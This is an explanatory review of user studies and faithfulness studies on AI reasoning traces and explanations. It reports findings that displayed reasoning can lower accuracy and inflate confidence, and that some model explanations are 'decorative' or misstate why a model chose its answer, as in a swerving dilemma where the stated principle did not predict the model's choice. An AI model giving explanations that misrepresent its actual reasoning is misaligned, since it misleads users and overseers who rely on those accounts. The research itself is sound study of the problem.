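All three groups thought they had answered about eight questions correctly, and a small bonus for an exact estimate gave them a reason to estimate carefully. Neither their estimates (p = 0.56) nor their confidence in each answer differed significantly between groups. The full-trace group overestimated most only because it scored lowest. It is more accurate to say that full traces lowered people's scores without their noticing than to say, as Fernandes and colleagues do, that traces inflated people's view of their own performance.

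Confidence was a poor guide to correctness in every group. Participants were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers about 59% of the time when they saw the AI's answer alone or a summary, and 56% of the time when they saw a full trace, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The researchers suggest that an enjoyable chat makes people think they did well. People who found the chat more interesting did overestimate their performance more, and participants rated both versions with reasoning as more interesting than the answer alone. But they gave these ratings after finishing all ten questions, so believing they had done well may have led them to rate the chat higher.

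### Why full traces might lower scores

Someone who copied every answer from either model would have scored about five. If the models gave the same answers in the chats as in the screening, the answer-only group, which averaged 6.18, must have corrected at least 1.18 of the model's five mistakes on average, and the full-trace group at least 0.46. According to the paper's discussion, the full-trace group matched the models' score, but the reported results show it scored significantly higher.

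These figures suggest that people copied more when they saw full traces, and their comments are consistent with this. About 35% of full-trace readers described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, compared with 27.5% of summary readers. Full-trace readers were also less likely to say they had worked out their own answer before comparing it with the model's (21%, compared with 29% of summary readers), but either difference could be due to chance.

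In an earlier workshop paper, also called *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026) proposed three explanations. A long trace may use up the attention people need to evaluate it, its fluent wording may create a feeling of understanding, or its argument may commit readers to a conclusion before they see the answer. The full study gives the first explanation little support, since people rated the workload about the same with full traces (45 out of 100) as with the answer alone (44). Still, about one in ten complained about the traces or shortened them, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

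Fernandes and colleagues also present the result as evidence against Vasconcelos and colleagues, whom they read as predicting that explanations requiring more effort will reduce overreliance. But according to Lim and colleagues' summary of the same work, people verify an answer only when verifying is easy enough. If so, a long trace should lead to more copying.

The experiment can't show that the length of the traces caused the harm, because the full-trace version also used a different model and hid the answer behind a button. The two models had the same score but may have made different mistakes or written in different styles. The button was supposed to help by giving people time to form their own view, so Fernandes and colleagues argue that the study probably understates the harm. But people who didn't press the button may have misjudged which answer the trace supported.

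In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw the trace and the answer together on problems they mostly couldn't check, and traces did not lower accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues suggest comparing gpt-oss-20b's traces with summaries of the same traces to isolate the effect of length. Their comparison of summaries with answers alone isn't confounded by a difference between models, because GPT-5 produced both.

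### Reasoning shown at once, after a delay or on request

Products such as ChatGPT usually hide the reasoning behind a menu that the user can open. Fernandes and colleagues left this design out to avoid adding another variable. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to it in *Seeing the Reasoning*. They showed 68 people an AI's answers to yes-or-no factual questions. The reasoning appeared with the answer for 23 people, after a short delay based on the length of the reasoning for 22, and only when they pressed a button for the other 23.

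Each person judged six answers, three with correct reasoning and three with reasoning that contained a mistake. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. Each of these endings appeared once with correct reasoning and once with faulty.

One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The correct reasoning places Miami in Florida, on the Atlantic. The faulty version first places it in California, then puts it on the Atlantic and concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. The AI correctly answers "no" in both versions.

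| | Trust in the information (1–5) | Answers accepted | Confidence in the decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown at once | 3.92 | 89% | 5.66 |
| After a delay | 3.91 | 95% | 5.60 |
| On request | 4.03 | 88% | 5.59 |
| Correct reasoning | 4.09 | 94% | 5.77 |
| Faulty reasoning | 3.81 | 86% | 5.47 |
| Worded as certain | 4.14 | 96% | 5.96 |
| Neither | 3.97 | 91% | 5.59 |
| Worded as uncertain | 3.75 | 84% | 5.31 |

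Timing had no significant effect on any of these measures, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed an effect. The results are compatible with anything from a delay lowering acceptance by about 3 points to raising it by about 15, compared with showing the reasoning at once. A mistake in the reasoning changed acceptance by only 8 points, so timing could matter just as much. Sun and colleagues also don't report how many people in the on-request group opened the reasoning. If few did, most of the group judged the answer without seeing the reasoning.

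The certainty statements had clearer effects. People accepted 96% of answers when the model wrote something like "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", and 84% when it expressed hesitation. This 12-point gap is at least as large as the difference in acceptance between correct and faulty reasoning, even though the statements were unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound.

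If all the answers were right, as in the Miami example, the acceptance rates can't measure appropriate reliance. Sun and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning was correct, which would have directly tested error detection, but they don't report the replies.

The paper also says that faulty reasoning lowered trust more than showing no reasoning did. No group saw answers without any reasoning available, so the study can't support this claim. Several participants asked for a summary first, with the option to open the full reasoning. The researchers recommend this design but didn't test it.

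### Verbal logic and picture puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students in science and engineering. Two used RAVEN puzzles, in which a person studies eight panels of shapes and chooses the missing ninth from eight options. The third used LSAT questions. In all three, students who answered more questions correctly earned more.

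The first experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven students solved each picture puzzle on their own, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. The explanation was either a few lines of text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap marking the parts of the picture that most affected another model's answer.

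| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any AI output | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Explanations didn't help students recover from the AI's mistakes. In the 98 cases where the AI wrongly disagreed with a student's first answer, the reported percentages imply that students were right 33 times before the explanation and 33 times afterward.

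For the other two experiments, the researchers chose ten questions for each condition so that the AI was right on six. A student who always copied it would therefore score 60%. A different group of 20 students used each form of help. One form was a display of the probability the AI assigned to each option. "Corrected" in the table means that a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

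| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Picture puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal logic | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal logic | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal logic | Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
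| Verbal logic | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

(The 57.0% is calculated from the two figures beside it.)

On the picture puzzles, students without AI help scored 24.6%. The four groups with help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. These groups differed in how often they corrected the AI, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.055). The choice of puzzles may also have contributed, because the researchers selected them separately for each condition and used different models.

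In the abstract of an earlier version, Cohen, Feng and Bloch say that probability displays and deferral to humans did significantly better than explanations on these puzzles. The revised paper doesn't repeat this claim. No group of students tried deferral. Instead, the researchers calculated the score for a rule that used the AI's answer when its top option led the second by more than 10 percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise. The result, 69.5%, is promising, but it comes from the same 20 students who saw the probabilities, and they answered without knowing about the rule.

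On verbal logic, students who saw the AI's explanation scored 24 points higher than students who saw only its answer, and they were the only group to score higher than they would have by copying the AI's answers. About 16 of those points came from following right answers more often and 8 from correcting wrong ones more often. Unlike the explanations in many earlier experiments, these helped in both ways, though students still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

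Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for accuracy and for error correction. One of the two is probably a copying mistake. The accuracy result is better supported, since the explanation group did significantly better than each of the other groups in separate comparisons.

### Why the task might matter

A reader can compare an explanation of a verbal question with the question's wording. If an AI explains the Voltaire question by saying that common sense isn't common and jumbo shrimp aren't jumbo, the reader can see both halves of the comparison on the page. If it instead chose the statement about the common good because both sentences contain the word "common", the reader could see that the sentences share a word but make different points.

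For a picture puzzle, the explanation might be that the inner shape gains a side in each column while the outer one keeps its shading. The reader has to work out which shapes are meant, check the claim across several panels and picture the missing one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating between words and pictures uses up attention.

The researchers also mention other possible causes, which their experiments can't separate. The written explanations for the picture puzzles may have been worse. Claude sometimes miscounted the shapes, so the researchers put the correct counts in its instructions for some puzzles. The probabilities also came from different sources. On the picture puzzles, a specialized network often spread its probabilities over several options, which could alert students that its answer was uncertain. On the LSAT questions, GPT-5 stated its own probabilities, which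 were often very high for wrong answers.

*Explaining Too Much?* is stronger evidence against the idea that written reasoning helps with verbal tasks. Fernandes and colleagues also used LSAT-style questions and GPT-5, yet their summaries didn't raise scores. One difference is that Cohen and colleagues asked for a sentence or two about each of the four options. If students saw all of these comments, they could use them to compare the AI's choice with the alternatives. A summary of how the model reached its answer may include much less about the other options.

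The expert explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) offer some support for this. The explanations for the right answers came from a test-preparation book. The book had none for the other options, so the researchers wrote an argument for each one. When the AI chose a wrong option, the expert text could therefore give students a reason to accept it.

The students in Cohen and colleagues' study also had more room to improve. When they saw only the AI's answers, they scored 48.5%, less than if they had copied those answers. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, the group that saw only the AI's answers already did better than the model. Groups of 20 also give much less certain results than groups of nearly 190.

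Written reasoning failed to help in another task of reading and judging text. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, people who screened real entries to a social-impact competition made better decisions with an AI's recommendation alone. Adding a written explanation made them follow the recommendation more often without improving their decisions. Unlike a logic question, a competition entry contains no argument that settles whether it deserves to advance, so an explanation may give the reader little to check.

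Nor can designers just choose drawings for visual tasks and text for verbal ones. *Graphionale* (2026) compared graphs of a model's reasoning with text. On verbal problems, graphs reduced over-trust among people who enjoy demanding thinking, although those people rated the graphs less usable and less helpful than the text. On visual problems, graphs made people's trust less accurate, whether or not they enjoyed such thinking. (A graph of an argument is still not a picture of the puzzle, so the reader may have just as much translating to do.)

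Whether the reader can verify the answer may matter more than the form of the task. Fernandes and colleagues propose testing this within a single kind of task, by comparing questions whose answers people can check using a calculator, a search or a software test to questions where they have no such help.

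## Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

A reader can use a step-level explanation to judge whether the argument for an answer is sound, or to learn what made the model give that answer. People seem to be poor at the second task. When 80 people tried to pick out which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace had affected a later one, they were right 29% of the time, and chance would give 25%. Explanations help language models predict what another model will do, but in a small study with people, explanations raised participants' confidence much more than their accuracy.

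### A sound proof that the model didn't use

Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The answer, 5,050, appears in many textbooks, so the model may recall it. It might then write that 1 + 100 = 101, 2 + 99 = 101 and so on for 50 pairs, and that 50 × 101 = 5,050.

A reader who follows this argument knows that the answer is right, even if the model didn't use the pairs to produce it. But she would be mistaken to conclude that the model found the answer by pairing numbers, and that mistake might lead her to trust the model too much with a less well-known sum.

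Faithfulness is how far the stated reasoning reflects what produced the model's answer. It matters more when the reader has no proof to check, for example when a model predicts whether a patient has heart disease. A doctor may want to know which symptoms the model relied on and whether it would give the same prediction for a similar patient.

### Guessing which sentence the model relied on

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg used 30 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved grade-school problems. To test whether an earlier sentence had affected a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence and had the model regenerate the later one. They turned off random sampling, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

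Each of the 80 readers had at least a bachelor's degree and answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had affected the target. As a hint, it also showed how the target would have begun without the sentence that affected it.

In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target sentence was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20."

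| Marked sentence | Did deleting it change the target? |
|---|---|
| And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. | No |
| First, let me note down the information given. | No |
| Seattle has 20 sheep. | Yes |
| That's straightforward. | No |

At least half of the readers chose the sentence about Charleston. The target uses that fact, but the trace repeats it immediately before the target, so deleting the earlier mention made no difference.

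| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average reader | 29.0% |
| Best reader | 48% |
| Most popular choice, all 50 questions | 40% |
| Most popular choice, 25 questions on which at least half agreed | 40% |
| Average reader, DeepSeek-R1 traces | 37.8% |
| Average reader, Qwen3 traces | 20.9% |

The abstract gives 42% for the questions with high agreement. The majority vote did better than individuals, and guessing would match its score across all 50 questions only about one time in seventy. But readers were no more likely to be right when more of them agreed. People with a technical background did no better than others, and neither did people who took longer.

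The test measures what the model writes next, which can differ from what the argument depends on. In another problem, the model worked out that 16 glasses cost $64, then wrote "Wait, is that right?" The sentence that led to this question was "Okay, let's see" at the beginning. Nobody could tell from the meaning of the text that, without that sentence, the model would have gone straight to stating the total.

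Perhaps the model was almost equally likely to check its work or to finish, so a trivial change could determine which it did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for such variation, because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question. Levy and colleagues kept the output fixed, which isolates the effect of the deletion but doesn't show how large it was. Repeating each deletion many times with sampling turned on would show how much the deleted sentence changed the odds.

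The experiment is good evidence that people can't reconstruct a model's process sentence by sentence. It says much less about whether they can check an argument, since a reader could follow every calculation about the sheep and still choose the wrong sentence. (Lim and colleagues' participants also often disagreed about which step was key, without any reference to what had affected the model.)

### Deleting a sentence to see whether the answer changes

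Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether each sentence affects the final answer. They had 16 models reason step by step, deleted one sentence at a time, and gave each model the question again with the remaining sentences. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity". The table shows some of their results:

| Model | Film reviews: positive or negative | Grade-school arithmetic | News topics | Medical questions |
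|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% | 39.0% | – |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% | 83.1% | – |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% | 74–88% | 24.4% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning, which has little effect on their answers. They think o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 do use their reasoning because developers trained them to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

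But an answer can also survive a deletion because the reasoning is redundant. Suppose a model solves the printer problem like this:

> The printer runs for 5 minutes and then for 3, which makes 8 minutes. At 12 pages a minute, it prints 96 pages. As a check, it prints 60 pages before the jam and 36 after it, which also makes 96.

Deleting any one of these sentences leaves enough to reach 96. The necessity would be zero even if the model had used all three.

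The test's design makes this more likely, because the model sees the question again and can solve the problem from scratch. The remaining sentences may also state the answer, since the researchers don't describe removing the sentence that does.

Their experiment with invented film reviews fits this explanation. It included three models whose reasoning was supposedly decorative. When a review contained a single clue, deleting a sentence of that reasoning changed the models' answers only 3% to 18% of the time. When the clues conflicted, as in a review that praised the story but criticized the acting, it changed them 28% to 35% of the time. If everything in a review points the same way, no single sentence of reasoning about it is likely to matter.

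Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain the lowest scores. If a model has k separate routes to an answer, they say, deleting one sentence disrupts at most one of them, so:

necessity ≤ 1/k

Two routes would be enough to explain GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, since deleting a sentence from one leaves the other intact. The researchers infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd, but their inequality implies at most 1,000.

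The highest scores are doubtful because the scoring program may often have been unable to read the answers. It would count an unreadable answer as a changed one, which would inflate necessity. When the researchers gave o4-mini a film-review question with a single sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, although a coin toss would have matched it about half the time. A similar problem had already occurred with Claude on news topics, where correcting the program lowered necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

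The same doubt applies to their claim that some models need reasoning even though the individual steps are interchangeable. Kimi's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 2% without reasoning to 96% with it. But without reasoning, Kimi also scored only 3% on film reviews. Changing the answer-format instructions didn't help, which the researchers take as proof that Kimi can't answer without reasoning, but even a model that guessed should get about half of the reviews right.

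*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a test that handles redundancy better by measuring a step's effect both with the other steps intact and with them altered. This can reveal a step's effect even when other steps would normally make up for its loss. About 35% of the steps written by the model Kimi-K2.6 had almost no effect on the answer. In some of the models' reasoning, the steps with almost no effect included ones where the model appeared to check its own work.

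A check like this can still help a reader. If 60 + 36 is 96, the sum supports the answer whether or not it influenced the model. But the reader shouldn't assume that the model would have changed its answer if the check had failed.

### Predicting what the model will do

If a model's explanation gives a patient's age as a reason to suspect heart disease, a reader might expect a different answer for a younger patient. Researchers can test faithfulness by checking whether an explanation helps predict the model's answers to similar questions. This is more practical than deleting sentences, because people often want an explanation so they know what to expect.

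*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the answer depended on the model and the task. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, employees' resignations and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the questions described real cases that differed in no more than two details.

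Five language models made the predictions, and no people took part. Each predictor saw a model's answer to one question and guessed its answer to the other, once with the model's explanation and once without. The researchers measured the benefit as the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

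For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%. This is a normalized gain of about 28%, since it removed 7.4 of the 26.0 percentage points of error. Across all 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Much of this gain didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. In the other four families, the models' own explanations also gave a larger gain, but the difference was smaller.

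A model's explanations seem to contain some information about its own criteria that an outsider can't supply, but most of the benefit comes from information that another model could provide. Part of the benefit also comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly predicted a change in 35% of cases without an explanation and 18% with one. Explanations raised the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about 5 percentage points and that of the other three by 11 or 12.

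Explanations can also mislead. For about 6% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, which is a coherent reason for that choice. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so a reader who relied on the principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

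In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with people as well as models. Twenty-eight students saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
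| Confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance, while confidence rose by more than a point. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that provide school lunches to eligible students, which helped a participant predict GPT-4's answer to a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations included a plausible detail that led people to abandon correct predictions, even though it didn't affect GPT-4's answer.

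Explanations appeared to help the model predictors much more, raising accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, while the students always had to choose. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 guessed on 57% of questions without an explanation and 91% with one. Its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84% to 88%.

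People's and models' predictions matched only about 60% of the time on the questions both judged, so Mayne and colleagues' results may not apply to people. On the other hand, the students might have gained more from explanations of decisions about patients, where a model can identify the symptom that mattered and the next case may differ only in that symptom.
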